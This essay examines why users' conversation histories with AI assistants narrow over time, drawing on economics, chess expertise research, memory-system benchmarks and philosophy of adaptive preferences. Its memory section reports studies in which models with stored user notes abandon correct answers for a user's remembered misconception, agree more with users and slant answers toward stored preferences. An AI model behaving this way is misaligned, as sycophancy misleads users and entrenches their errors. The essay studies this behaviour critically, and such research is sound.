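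Suppose that the programmer can at first use an hour with the assistant to solve one coding problem or make one good dinner plan. After a year, she can solve three problems in an hour but still make only one dinner plan. Because a solved problem now takes a third as long as a dinner plan, she may well move time from cooking to code without caring any less about food. Stigler and Becker turn this into a general principle and try to explain changes in behavior through changes in costs and income instead of taste. They admit that nobody could prove such a principle directly. It is useful in reading a history as a warning that someone can drop a topic without losing interest in it.

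Greater skill doesn't always increase a topic's share of a history, though. Stigler and Becker show that people who come to appreciate music more don't necessarily spend more time on it. Their time is more likely to rise when demand is elastic, meaning that people want much more of something as it becomes easier to get. If the programmer has an endless list of projects, she may spend more hours on code as she improves. If her job involves only six problems a week, she needs two hours instead of six, and code becomes a smaller part of her history. Someone who learns to do their own tax return may stop asking about tax.

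Research on expertise helps explain why the remaining questions become more specific. *Inflexibility of Experts*, by Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, reviews theories in which chess players store many patterns in memory and learn to tell them apart by small details. A beginner sees an attack on the king, while a master also notices that one bishop stands on a different square. Similarly, the programmer comes to see a dozen different problems in what once seemed like "a database problem". An analyst who used a single label for code would miss this added variety.

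There is some evidence that long-standing users ask harder questions. Anthropic estimated the years of schooling needed to understand each prompt and found that this rose by almost one year for each year since the person had signed up. People who had signed up at least six months earlier were also about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation. The gap shrank to about 3 points within the same narrow task, which suggests that part of the advantage came from bringing Claude more suitable tasks. With further controls for the model, the type of use and the country, it was about 4 points. However, Claude itself judged which conversations succeeded, and early adopters may have been more skilled from the start. Long-standing users' activity was also slightly less concentrated than that of newer users, so harder questions don't have to mean fewer kinds of question.

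Stigler and Becker also consider activities that reduce a person's consumption capital. A heroin user gets less euphoria from the same dose over time, and may take more while enjoying it less. Similarly, a programmer who let the assistant do all her thinking might need more and more conversations to solve the same number of problems. Stigler and Becker suggest using price to tell good habits from bad ones, because people cut back a lot on a beneficial habit when it becomes more expensive but hardly at all on a harmful one. This test would often fail for assistants, because a programmer whose job depends on one would keep paying for it after a steep price rise even if it was good for her.

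### Being narrow from the start

Some people's histories are narrow because their interests are narrow. *Personalized Benchmarking* describes one Chatbot Arena user with only four main topic clusters, who asked mostly about history, government and civilization, and another with more than twenty clusters, who asked about a wide range of subjects. If each user's questions were spread evenly across their clusters, and the second user had exactly twenty, their entropies would be 2 bits and 4.32 bits. That difference of 2.32 bits is larger than the clerk's whole fall of 1.74 bits. Some of it may come from how many questions each user asked, since the paper's 115 users each asked between 25 and 380 different questions.

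A snapshot like this shows how broad someone's range of topics is but not whether it has changed. The history enthusiast may always have been at 2 bits, while the other user could give up fourteen of twenty topics and still look broader, at 2.58 bits. If an interest was stable all along, entropy should be low in the first months and stay low, apart from random variation and perhaps a few early experiments.

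That random variation can look like narrowing. Suppose each person's range varies between three and five effective topics from month to month, with no trend. If an analyst selects people whose first month was unusually broad, most of them will have a narrower second month, just as unusually tall parents tend to have children shorter than themselves. A company that looked for narrowing only among its most varied new users would therefore find many cases, even with no trend.

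Differences between users seem to be large and to appear early. Hicke and Tomlinson found that the gaps between occasional and frequent Copilot users were about ten times as large as the changes within individual users, and that people who later became frequent users stood out from the beginning. These comparisons covered features such as message complexity, not the range of topics. Zhu and colleagues found that each person's phrasing settled with experience of the same assistant, but different people's phrasing didn't become more alike.

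It is harder to tell a lasting trait from an early habit. Among people who used "please" in their first five sessions, it appeared in 29 percent of later sessions, compared with 2.5 percent among everyone else. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as evidence that early attempts shape later ones. But the same result would appear if some people were simply more polite throughout, so they used a statistical model that gives each person their own baseline tendency to say "please." The effect remained very large, but this doesn't rule out politeness as the explanation. Each person either said "please" early or didn't, so the model can't compare the same person with and without early use. It has to assume that early use is unrelated to the baseline, which is false if polite people are more likely to say "please" early.

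The same difficulty applies to topics. Someone who asks about Roman history in the first week and again a year later may have loved it since childhood, or may have tried it first and got used to it. Stigler and Becker's account of music gives a reason to take the second possibility seriously, since people with little consumption capital get little out of their first concert. A person who asks the assistant about poetry once, understands half the answer and goes back to Rome might have come to love poetry with more practice, even though their narrow range looks like a fixed preference from the outside.

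### Giving up too early

Task fit depends on people judging the assistant correctly, and they often do so on very little evidence. Suppose the assistant succeeds 70 percent of the time at each of the clerk's three best tasks, while her alternatives succeed 50 percent of the time. If she tries each task once and drops it after a failure, she has a 30 percent chance of dropping each one and a 0.7³, or about 34 percent, chance of keeping all three. If she tries each task three times and drops it after two failures, her chance of wrongly dropping it falls to about 22 percent for each task.

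When the clerk overrates the assistant, the mistake tends to correct itself. If it gets a train time right by luck, she will ask again and eventually miss a train. But if an unlucky bad translation makes her stop asking, she never sees the good translations it would have produced. Early bad luck therefore does more lasting damage than early good luck. Topic entropy can't reveal that she was wrong to drop translations. She ends up with two topics and 1 bit, which makes her look even more specialized than if she had chosen well.

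How often real users do this is unclear. Zhu and colleagues found that people who varied their phrasing more early on stayed longer. Early failures may drive away people who try only one approach, or curious people may both vary their phrasing and stay longer.

### The competency trap

Skill can also keep people attached to a method that is no longer the best. In *Organizational Learning*, Levitt and March (1988) describe how using a procedure makes an organization better at it, so the procedure succeeds more and is used more. This specialization is useful if the procedure is the one with the most potential. In a competency trap, good results with an inferior procedure keep people from practicing a superior one enough to make it worth using.

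Suppose the clerk writes letters by pasting an old one into the assistant and asking for changes, which saves her 14 minutes a letter. A new feature can draft letters from her files. It saves only 8 minutes on the first letter, because she doesn't know how to use it, but the saving grows by 2 minutes with each letter, up to 24. After three letters she is 12 minutes worse off than if she had kept to the old method, and she breaks even only after the seventh. If she stops after the third, she will conclude that the old method is better, and her experience so far will support that conclusion.

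According to Levitt and March, the trap is most dangerous when newer procedures are better than older ones, as is usually the case with AI. It is easier to escape when the improvement is very large, which fits the people who began to vary their phrasing again when they moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Settling quickly on one of several procedures increases the risk, while mastering a new one quickly reduces it. On this account, an assistant's users are at some risk, because their phrasing settles within about five sessions.

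### When a familiar solution hides a better one

The clerk tried the new feature, but people can also overlook a better method while they are looking for one. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, from a German word for a mental set. Abraham Luchins demonstrated it in 1942 with puzzles about water jugs. In one, a person has jugs that hold 21, 127 and 3 units and must measure out 100. The solution is to fill the largest jug, pour off 21, and then pour off 3 twice. After five problems with this solution, people received two that could also be solved in a much shorter way. For example, with jugs of 23, 49 and 3, they could get 20 units by the old method or by taking 3 from 23.

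Bilalić and colleagues recount that more than 80 percent of the people Luchins tested missed the shorter method after five practice problems. Luchins then gave people a problem that only the shorter method could solve, and 64 percent failed it. In a control group that had skipped the practice problems, 5 percent failed.

Solving five puzzles doesn't make anyone an expert, so Bilalić and colleagues tested chess players. They showed the players a position with a famous checkmate in five moves, called the smothered mate, and a less familiar one in three. The players had unlimited time and were told to find the shortest win. Those who missed it then saw nearly the same position, with one bishop moved so that the smothered mate no longer worked but the shorter solution did. Weaker players saw only this second version.

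| Players | Standard deviations above the average player | Found the short mate with the familiar one available | Found it with the familiar one blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 Grand Masters | 5.5 | 100% | not needed |
| 6 International Masters | 5 | 50% | 100% |
| 11 Masters | 4 | 18% | 100% |
| 11 Candidate Masters | 3 | 0% | 100% |
| 8 Class A | 2 | not tested | 63% |
| 8 Class B | 1 | not tested | 13% |
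| 8 Class C | 0 | not tested | 0% |

With the familiar mate on the board, Masters did about as well as Class B players did without it. Bilalić and colleagues estimate that the familiar solution lowered the experts' performance by about three standard deviations of skill. The groups are small, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain, but a second experiment with four other positions gave a similar estimate. Other strong players underestimated the effect, guessing that 59 percent of Candidate Masters would find the short mate when none did.

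The players didn't realize what they had missed. Bilalic and McLeod (2014) describe one who refused to believe that the short mate had been there all along: "I would have noticed such a simple solution." All the players looked for something better after spotting the smothered mate, and those who failed searched for about as long as those who succeeded. *Why good thoughts block better ones* (2008) reports from eye tracking that chess experts kept looking at parts of the board related to their first solution, even while they said they were searching for another. If users of an assistant are similar, asking them whether they still consider alternatives won't reveal much.

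The Grand Masters' perfect score is evidence against the idea that expertise itself makes people rigid. Bilalić and colleagues conclude that people become more flexible by gaining expertise. But the best players knew the rare solutions to their problems well enough to recall them within seconds. Most users of an assistant are nowhere near that level in any subject, so the result gives little reason to expect the same flexibility from them.

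A third experiment comes closest to the situation of someone who once gave up on an assistant. Twelve players who specialized in a particular chess opening first saw a position in which its standard plan worked. In the second position, one piece stood on a different square, which made the plan fail, and all twelve rejected it. In the third, that piece was still in the way, but other changes made the plan work again. Four of the five Grand Masters realized that it worked, but none of the seven other players did. Most of those seven thought of the plan and dismissed it. The clerk would make the same mistake if the assistant gained access to live train times in July and she still didn't ask it about them because she remembered, correctly, that it had been wrong in January.

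## How an assistant can narrow what a user sees and asks

The clerk and the programmer narrowed their histories through their own choices, wise or not. An assistant with persistent memory could do some of the narrowing for a user. Suppose the assistant has stored a complaint the retired teacher made about immigration, and because of it answers his request for local news with a story about housing for asylum seekers. He asks three questions about the story, and the assistant saves notes on those too, so it has more material about immigration the next time he asks for news.

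Researchers have tested most of the links in this chain separately. They have good evidence about what happens inside the software but much less about what the person does next.

### What the assistant keeps

In many memory systems, a language model reads each conversation and writes short notes about the user. Later answers rely on these notes instead of the whole conversation, so they depend on what the notes leave out. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) tested this with about 600 questions from science, medicine and ethics. For each question, one AI model played a user with a plausible misconception and another played the assistant. The researchers then put the question to a model in a new conversation, along with either the full earlier conversation or a commercial memory system's notes on it. They counted how often the model answered correctly without any history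 but chose the user's wrong answer when given the history.

On the ethical questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did this 5.7 percent of the time when it had the full conversation. With notes from the memory systems Mem0, MemOS and Zep, the rates were 41.2, 34.3 and 18.1 percent. The rate rose much less on science and medicine, from 1.1 percent to between 2.6 and 3.7 percent.

Bensal and colleagues trace most of the problem to the note-taking, which tended to keep the user's claim and drop the assistant's objection. With Mem0, the rate was nearly the same whether the simulated assistant had supported the misconception (43.7 percent) or argued against it (42.1 percent). Zep's notes kept more of the assistant's side, and the rate with Zep fell from 24.8 to 15.7 percent when the assistant argued back. In the teacher's first conversation about rents, the words "probably" and "a little" came from the assistant,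 so a system like Mem0 might save only that he thinks newcomers raised the rents.

The way a system presents its memories matters too. When the researchers gave models the full conversation with the instructions normally used for memories, the rate on ethical questions was 21.4 percent, compared with 12.6 percent with minimal instructions. Models may take text more seriously when told it is a memory.

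Memory doesn't have to have these effects. Replacing Mem0's notes with a prose summary of both sides of the conversation, at roughly the same length, cut the rate from 41.0 to 12.8 percent. Memory can also improve answers: when the simulated user had been right and the model wrong, Mem0's notes led the model to the right answer on about 87 percent of the ethical questions. Bensal and colleagues used invented conversations and services sold to developers, so their figures may not hold for the memory built into ChatGPT.

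### Fewer different answers

Tan and colleagues studied how retrieving memories for a new question affects response diversity, the number of meaningfully different answers an assistant gives when someone asks it the same open question repeatedly. Their benchmark, MemBubble, contains 1,000 cases built from real conversations in WildChat and a similar collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M.

In each case, a person had revealed a lasting preference in a conversation, and the researchers wrote an open question about the same category of thing in a different situation. If someone liked to write one kind of cloud program in Python, the question would ask for a programming language for some other job. The preferred option was a reasonable answer, but the question didn't call for it. The researchers hid the original conversation among up to 50 unrelated ones, processed the whole history with five memory mechanisms,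 and had six models answer each question ten times. Another model grouped the answers that were equivalent for the user's purposes, and the researchers calculated the Shannon entropy from the group sizes.

In one case, a French-speaking jazz lover had praised the guitarist Pat Metheny while getting help with a short text. The test question asked for a musician to represent a country at a cultural diplomatic event. Without memory, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna named the cellist Yo-Yo Ma seven times and three other musicians once each, which gives an entropy of 1.36 bits, the same as for the teacher's later topics. With four of the five memory mechanisms, the model named Metheny all ten times, an entropy of 0 bits, and with the fifth it named him nine times. A few of the answers had him representing France, although he is American.

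Memory reduced the entropy of the answers by an average of 34 percent across all models and mechanisms. When GPT-5.6 Luna had memory, all ten of its answers were equivalent for about 34 percent of the questions, compared with about 6 percent when it had no memory.

| What the model received | What it contained | Average change in entropy from no memory |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | Every conversation | +2% |
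| MemoryOS | Recent exchanges, grouped older ones and a long-term profile | −22% |
| NaiveRAG | The past conversations most similar to the question | −23% |
| MemoryBank | Past exchanges, summaries and a portrait of the user | −40% |
| A-Mem | Linked notes on past exchanges | −40% |
| Mem0 | Short facts taken from conversations | −47% |

The full history contained the same preference but barely changed the average entropy. Selecting and condensing the history seems to make one preference stand out, much as Bensal and colleagues found it did with one opinion.

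However, the 34 percent figure doesn't apply to everyday use. Tan and colleagues kept only questions that had drawn varied answers without memory, which left more room for variety to fall. Each question also belonged to the same category as a stored preference, and it is unknown how often that happens in ordinary use.

The background conversations came from other people, so they rarely reflected the same preference. Adding more of them generally reduced the loss. With MemoryOS, the models gave 1.27 fewer distinct answers than without memory when the history contained only the original conversation, but 0.40 fewer when the researchers started from 100 background conversations. A long and varied history might therefore protect a user from narrow answers. This would probably protect the teacher less, because most of his other conversations are also about immigration.

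Users can't easily undo the effect. Tan and colleagues found that raising the temperature, which makes a model's word choices more random, helped little above the usual value of 1.0. Telling the model to give every user a novel answer also helped little. Rewording the question in ten ways made the answers more varied both with and without memory, so the gap between the two remained.

When personalization makes a model's answers less varied, it can remove useful options. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, tested this with a benchmark called PRISK, which combines 50 invented people with 100 requests for advice. They pooled about 20 options per request from the models' answers and marked which would be useful to each person. Without personal information, the 13 models mentioned an average of 81 percent of the useful options.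 This fell to 55 percent with retrieved memories, 43 percent with a profile of the person, and 40 percent with both. Which options disappeared depended partly on traits such as gender, age and physical health.

These numbers probably overstate the harm. An answer with four well-chosen suggestions scores worse on this measure than a list of ten, though many people would prefer the shorter answer. A separate statistical analysis by Wang and colleagues also found that the profile mattered more than the memories, but estimated much smaller effects for both. Human raters also did not find the answers less useful in proportion to how much personalization had changed them.

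### When a stored preference should count

Some loss of variety is the purpose of personalization. A vegetarian who asks for dinner ideas doesn't want a steak recipe for the sake of diversity. Tan and colleagues accept that people could disagree about whether a preference applied to some of their questions. Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, offer a way to decide. They distinguish cases where the assistant should ignore a stored preference, use it alongside general suggestions, or let it determine the answer. The right choice depends on what the user most likely wants:

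P(i | q, m) ∝ P(q | i, m) × P(i | m)

Here i is the user's intent, q is the question and m is the assistant's memory. The last term is how likely the intent is, given that memory. The term before it is how likely a person with that intent would be to word the question this way.

Suppose the assistant estimates from its notes about the teacher that there is a 60 percent chance he wants news about immigration and a 40 percent chance he wants general news. He asks, "What's in the local news?" If he wanted immigration stories, he would probably have mentioned immigration, so he would use this wording only 10 percent of the time. If he wanted general news, he might use it 60 percent of the time. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 for immigration and 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 for general news, so general news is four times as likely. An assistant that used only its notes would have chosen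 immigration.

Feng and colleagues built a benchmark, RPEval, to test whether models make this kind of judgment. When the right choice was to ignore a single preference, people recognized this 86 percent of the time, and the four models did so between 6 and 38 percent of the time. When there were several irrelevant preferences, people rejected all of them in 75 percent of cases, and no model did so in more than 12 percent. The results give mixed support to Feng and colleagues' claim that more capable models are worse at ignoring preferences. The smallest model did worst with one preference, while GPT-5 did worst with several. Newer models have since replaced all four.

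Feng and colleagues use the term "filter bubble" for answers that stick to a user's preferences when general suggestions would also have been appropriate. Models often made this error but rarely ignored a relevant preference. Making models weigh the wording of the question against the memory fixed about 80 percent of the bad cases the researchers had collected from a commercial assistant.

In *BenchPreS*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found that ten models could recall every stored preference but still applied many where they didn't belong, such as by adding jokes to a letter to a bank. Google's Gemini 3 Pro applied preferences in 86 percent of the cases where it should have ignored them. When the researchers told it to apply only suitable preferences, that rate fell to 13 percent, and it still applied most of the suitable ones.

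Prompting worked much better for Yoon and colleagues than for Tan and colleagues, perhaps because Yoon and colleagues asked models to judge whether a preference was suitable, while Tan and colleagues asked for novelty. The kind of preference probably matters too. Wang and colleagues had models consider whether they needed the personal information before answering, which removed many irrelevant remarks about the user but restored few of the missing options. GPT-5.4 mini went from mentioning 39 percent of the useful options to 45 percent, still far below the 87 percent it mentioned without personal information. A model can easily leave out a joke, but it may not detect that a preference has affected which options it considered.

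### Memory and agreement

Too much agreement is a bigger concern for viewpoint narrowing than too few suggestions. Researchers call a model sycophantic when it favors agreement with the user over accuracy or balance. *PersistBench* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of stored information that can encourage sycophancy: strong beliefs, a self-image the model can flatter, and claims of expertise. If the teacher had once mentioned that he taught economics, the assistant might accept his theory about rents for that reason alone.

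In *MemSyco-Bench*, Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three models neutral factual questions with and without a memory of a user's mistaken belief. One such memory was that the user had learned at school that the Great Wall of China is visible from space with the naked eye. The memories made all three models less accurate. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy fell from 56 to 40 percent, and its rate of sycophantic answers rose from 24 to 52 percent. This can happen even if the user doesn't repeat the belief or remember mentioning it.

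Most of this research relies on invented users, but Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 American students for *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. They then gave five models Reddit posts in which people asked whether they had behaved badly, and recorded how often the models found no fault with the writer. Adding a memory profile of a student increased that rate by 45 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 percent for GPT-4.1 Mini.

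The other two models, Llama 4 Scout and GPT-5.1, behaved differently. Memory profiles made no significant difference to Llama 4 Scout, but full conversations increased its agreement by 25 percent, and even invented conversations increased it by 15 percent. Some of the effect may therefore come from having a long conversation in view, whatever it contains. GPT-5.1, the newest of the five, showed no significant change with either profiles or conversations. However, Bensal and colleagues found a large effect in GPT-5.2, so newer models have not necessarily solved the problem. Their test was harsher because the notes contained a mistaken opinion about the question the model had to answer.

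Jain and colleagues also asked the students to rate how well explanations of political topics matched their own views. The explanations moved towards a student's views only when the model had guessed those views correctly, and the shift was about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. GPT-4.1 Mini guessed the politics of 71 percent of the students at least somewhat accurately, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so for 45 percent.

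Wang and colleagues provide more direct evidence that the stored preference itself causes the tilt. When they switched the preference in a user's profile from one side to the other, 95 percent of the answers switched sides too.

### From the answer back to memory

A slanted answer changes the history only if the user acts on it. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) compared people's beliefs before and after they read an AI response. In 29 percent of cases, the response confirmed what the person thought and they came to believe it more strongly. In 21 percent, the response took the opposite side and they switched to it. In 22 percent, their belief didn't change.

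People who are this easy to influence can be moved in either direction. An assistant that disagreed with the teacher would have a fair chance of changing his mind, but that chance would shrink if memory made the assistant more agreeable. The experiment measured beliefs right after a response, so it doesn't show how long the changes lasted or what people would have asked next. The idea that users ask narrower questions because memory biased an earlier answer is still mostly conjecture, and users can also ask one-sided questions for reasons unrelated to memory.

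A memory system can almost certainly save the follow-up questions, since it processes them in the same way as earlier messages. It is unclear whether the notes become one-sided as they accumulate. Tan and colleagues used fixed histories, so no answer in their experiment affected a later memory. Xiang and colleagues point out that one memory can influence many later conversations, but this follows from how the systems work and doesn't show how often it happens.

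One result suggests that a chatbot's memory encourages people to tell it more about themselves. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days. The number of personal details they shared rose by about 0.16 per session when the chatbot had no memory and by about 0.25 when it remembered earlier sessions. The finding was exploratory, and the groups' averages over the five days didn't differ significantly. People also didn't feel that they were sharing more.

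The loop can also run in the other direction. When the simulated users in Bensal and colleagues' study admitted their mistake, Mem0's notes misled the model on ethical questions 6.9 percent of the time, down from 42.1 percent. If the teacher told the assistant that he had changed his mind about rents, its later answers would probably change too. But he is less likely to change his mind if the assistant has stopped giving him reasons to.

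### When people and AI count each other's beliefs as evidence

Qiu and colleagues describe a related loop that works through training. Companies train models partly on what users say and prefer, and users then learn from the models. A user may take the AI's opinion as independent support for a belief that the AI learned from users in the first place, and so count the same evidence twice.

In the mathematical model, one AI and N − 1 people all try to estimate the same unknown quantity. Each person keeps collecting noisy evidence, tells the AI their current estimate and confidence, and hears its combined view. The AI gives each person's confidence a weight of λ1, and each person gives the AI's confidence a weight of λ2. A weight of 1 leaves the stated confidence unchanged, and a weight of 0.1 divides it by ten.

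Suppose the AI's confidence rises by one unit for no good reason. Each person's confidence then rises by λ2, and the AI takes λ1λ2 back from each of them. In total it gets back:

(N − 1)λ1λ2

If this number is greater than 1, the AI gets back more confidence than it gave out, and the excess grows exponentially. New evidence arrives only at a steady rate, so it can't keep up. Accidental errors in the early evidence come to dominate, and the group has zero probability of ever settling on the truth. If the number is 1 or less, the group reaches the truth. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 on both sides are enough to push the number above 1.

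For one person with a private assistant, N is 2 and the condition becomes λ1λ2 > 1. This kind of lock-in can't happen if neither gives the other's statements a weight above 1, which means taking them at face value. But suppose a memory system gives the teacher's remarks a weight of 1.5, and he gives the assistant's answers a weight of 0.8. The product is 1.2, so confidence grows by 20 percent on every round trip and by a factor of more than 9,000 after 50 round trips. These weights are invented, and real ones would be hard to measure. But when GPT-5.2 abandons a correct answer because of a remembered opinion, it behaves as though λ1 were above 1 for that question.

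Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the model leaves out much of what keeps people in touch with reality, such as checking facts. They also ran a simulation in which 100 copies of GPT-4.1 Nano repeatedly consulted an authority that had learned its views from them. On all four topics, the copies converged towards one extreme. But the authority was also GPT-4.1 Nano, so the convergence may reflect how GPT-4.1 Nano behaves more than how people do.

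To look for the effect in real conversations, Qiu and colleagues turned to a year of WildChat data. Their main analysis covered value-laden concepts, meaning those related to morality, politics or religion. They didn't want to rely on topic entropy, which treats gun control and gun rights as no more alike than gun control and gardening. Instead, they arranged millions of concepts in a tree, with related concepts on the same branch, and defined a measure called lineage diversity:

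D = 1 − log(average of T/B) / log T

T is the number of concepts in the whole tree, and B is the size of the smallest branch that contains both concepts in a pair drawn at random from users' messages. D is 1 if every pair is so unrelated that only the whole tree contains both concepts, and 0 if users mention only a single concept. In a tree of a million concepts, if B is 1,000 for every pair, T/B is also 1,000 and D is 0.5.

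Over the year, the lineage diversity of value-laden concepts fell in conversations with GPT-4 and rose in conversations with GPT-3.5. The better evidence for a training loop is that the trend in diversity turned downward on each of three dates when WildChat switched to a new version of a model. Most other influences change gradually, so these sudden turns suggest that the new versions contributed. But people may also have used the new versions differently because the models' abilities had changed.

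Qiu and colleagues then followed the most active 1 percent of users to see whether the version changes affected individuals. All six of their measures pointed to a loss of diversity, but the loss was statistically significant for only two, topic entropy and the average difference between the topics of two conversations. The main measure, lineage diversity of value-laden concepts, narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07). The six measures also overlap heavily, so their agreement is weaker support than six separate studies would be.

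Qiu and colleagues suggest another explanation for the opposite trends in GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Users may have moved specialized tasks from one model to the other. As with the programmer's move to Claude Code, this could happen without any change in users' interests. They leave the cause open but doubt that this explains everything, because the two models also differed widely in the diversity of value-laden concepts, which a division of labor between strong and cheap models shouldn't affect much.

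Even a clear result would have been weak evidence about persistent memory, because the proposed loop depends on training on many people's data, which takes months and affects everyone who uses the model. The teacher's notes can change his answers the next day, and they affect only his own.

### The missing evidence about people

The trial by Akbulut and colleagues comes closest to testing how memory affects people. They randomly assigned participants to a chatbot without memory, one that remembered earlier sessions, or one with a profile based on a survey. Participants noticed the personalization, but it had little effect. After five days, those whose chatbot remembered earlier sessions felt no closer to it than those whose chatbot had no memory. They were also about as confident in their own abilities and no more likely to accept impossible suggestions from the chatbot. They did accept somewhat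 more of its plausible suggestions, though this was another exploratory finding.

Akbulut and colleagues also report that people became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. This could narrow the range of views they hear, but it happened whether or not the chatbot had memory. Repeated chatbot use may have caused this change, although the trial had no comparison group that went without a chatbot.

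Five days may be too short for memory to have much effect, and the researchers planned the trial to detect only effects of about 0.3 standard deviations or more. The researchers also chose the topic of every session, so participants could not drop topics, and did not measure the range of views participants considered. Researchers have measured narrower answers in several ways, but no study has yet shown that an assistant's memory makes its users narrower.

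## What would make a narrowing harmful to the person

Proving that an assistant's memory narrowed someone would not prove that it harmed them. Suppose a man who is trying to give up gambling tells his assistant never to discuss odds or fixtures with him again. It stores the request and refuses whenever he gives in and asks. Football, which used to fill half his history, disappears from it. The assistant caused most of that narrowing, and he is grateful for it.

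A gardener asked an assistant about a rash in early 2024, got three poor answers and stopped asking it about her health. Nobody steered her away from the topic, and her decision was sensible, but it could still leave her worse off if she has no doctor and the assistant has improved since.

Causes can also overlap. Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) describes two people who turn on the same light at the same moment with separate switches, neither aware of the other. Each is fully responsible for turning on the light, though not solely responsible. The retired teacher's anger and the assistant's notes about it might each have been enough to fill his history with conversations about immigration. Finding one cause would not rule out the other or show that he was worse off.

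The cause of a narrowing matters for deciding who should correct it, but judging whether it is harmful requires a separate standard. Philosophers offer at least four: whether the person approves of the narrowing on reflection, whether they can still weigh contrary evidence, whether they can still change course, and how the narrowing affects other people. These standards lead to different judgments about the programmer, the teacher, the gardener, and a historian who asks only about Baltic trading towns in the fourteenth century.

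### Approval on reflection

Frankfurt distinguishes first-order desires to do something from second-order desires to have certain desires. He calls wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act a second-order volition. He illustrates this with three drug addicts whose cravings are equally irresistible. The unwilling addict wants the desire to abstain to prevail, but it never does. The "wanton" addict doesn't care which desire prevails. The willing addict is delighted to be addicted and would try to revive the craving if it faded.

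The gambler has the same conflict as the unwilling addict, but his assistant helps him act on the right desire. If the teacher goes to bed most nights wishing he had spent the evening on something else, he is like the unwilling addict, and his narrowing is harmful by this standard. If he has never thought about how he spends his evenings, he has not approved of it, and one can only guess what he would say if he did think about it.

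The best argument for this standard is that it leaves the judgment to the person whose life it is. A historian who has spent thirty years studying a few Baltic towns may seem too narrow to a neighbor with twenty hobbies, but she knows better than he does what the work is worth to her. The standard also avoids treating every message as a sign of approval, since people often want things they would rather not want.

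A person may approve of a narrowing only because it has changed what they want. Elster's *Sour grapes* (1983) is named after the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. If only satisfied wants matter, the fox loses nothing by going without. But he dislikes the grapes only because he can't have them, so his dislike can't justify keeping them from him. Elster calls such wants adaptive preferences. Similarly, someone whose assistant now suggests only jazz may come to say they never cared for other music.

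Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, considers whether a well-known account of autonomy could solve this problem. Gerald Dworkin defined autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's first-order preferences and to accept them or try to change them in light of higher-order ones. Marilyn Friedman's counterexample is a woman whose upbringing taught her to obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, and she wants to be rid of that reluctance because it is disobedient. Her disapproval comes from her upbringing, so the reluctance seems more autonomous than the disapproval. The teacher's occasional boredom with immigration might be like her reluctance, even if he believes on reflection that a good citizen ought to stay angry.

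Colburn's solution is to look at how the preference arose. The problem is covert influence, where the preference has an explanation that the person is necessarily unaware of. The fox could hardly go on believing the grapes were sour if he realized why he believed it. An unconscious process can't be enough to make a preference a problem, because hunger usually arises unconsciously too. Someone who knowingly fits their ambitions to what is possible is doing something different, which Elster and Colburn call character planning.

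The gambler's request is a clear case of character planning. The teacher's case depends largely on how he would react to learning that the assistant had been choosing his local news because of one stored complaint. If he wouldn't mind and would keep reading, the influence was hidden from him but not covert in Colburn's sense. If he would lose interest on finding out, his approval counts for little. So the way an assistant influences someone can affect whether their approval counts, but its involvement alone doesn't.

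Other philosophers judge preferences by what people need to live well. In *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001), Nussbaum argues that some existing preferences are bad bases for social policy. Her list of central human capabilities includes things that many women have not wanted for themselves. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), Khader sets three conditions for an adaptive preference: it is inconsistent with basic flourishing, it formed in conditions that don't support flourishing, and the person might give it up after examining it and experiencing better conditions. Unlike Elster, Khader doesn't require the preference to be irrational or unconscious.

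The gardener's case shows how the two accounts differ. She judged the assistant on three real answers, so unlike the fox, she isn't deceiving herself. But if she has no doctor and a few good answers would change her mind, her avoidance of health questions might meet all of Khader's conditions. However, Khader and Nussbaum were writing about women who face deprivation and oppression, and few topics in a typical history matter that much. Basic flourishing may require health care, but a person can flourish without asking an assistant about films.

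*Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?* (2017) raises a different objection, arguing that critics who see adaptive preferences everywhere rely on a questionable idea of what a preference is. People who have resigned themselves to a bad situation may still prefer a better one, even if they do nothing to get it. On this view, the gardener never stopped preferring good health advice, and her history shows only that she doesn't expect to get it from the assistant.

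A person's values can also change over time, which makes it unclear whether their past or present self's approval should count. In his 2019 book *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Richard Pettigrew treats a person's past, present and future selves rather like a group making a joint decision, and takes a weighted average of how much each values an outcome. Suppose the teacher would once have rated a varied life at 8 out of 10 and a life devoted to immigration at 3, but now rates them at 4 and 7. With equal weights, the varied life scores 6 and the narrow one 5. If the earlier self's weight is w, the varied life scores 4 + 4w and the narrow one 7 − 4w, so the varied life scores higher only if w is above 3/8. This calculation doesn't determine what w should be, and the teacher today may see no reason to give his former self that much weight.

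### Weighing contrary evidence

A second standard is whether the person can still encounter and weigh evidence against their beliefs, because the teacher could approve of how he spends his evenings and still be wrong about the rents.

A person can lose this ability in two main ways. Nguyen's *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* defines an epistemic bubble as a social structure that leaves out relevant sources, perhaps by accident. In an echo chamber, members also learn to distrust outside sources. Nguyen imagines someone who gets all their news from intelligent, reliable professors of aesthetics. The professors would report every development in opera and ballet but might not mention that the country was sliding into fascism. Each professor is trustworthy, but the group as a whole leaves out important news. An assistant can have the same fault even if every story it gives the teacher about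 immigration is accurate.

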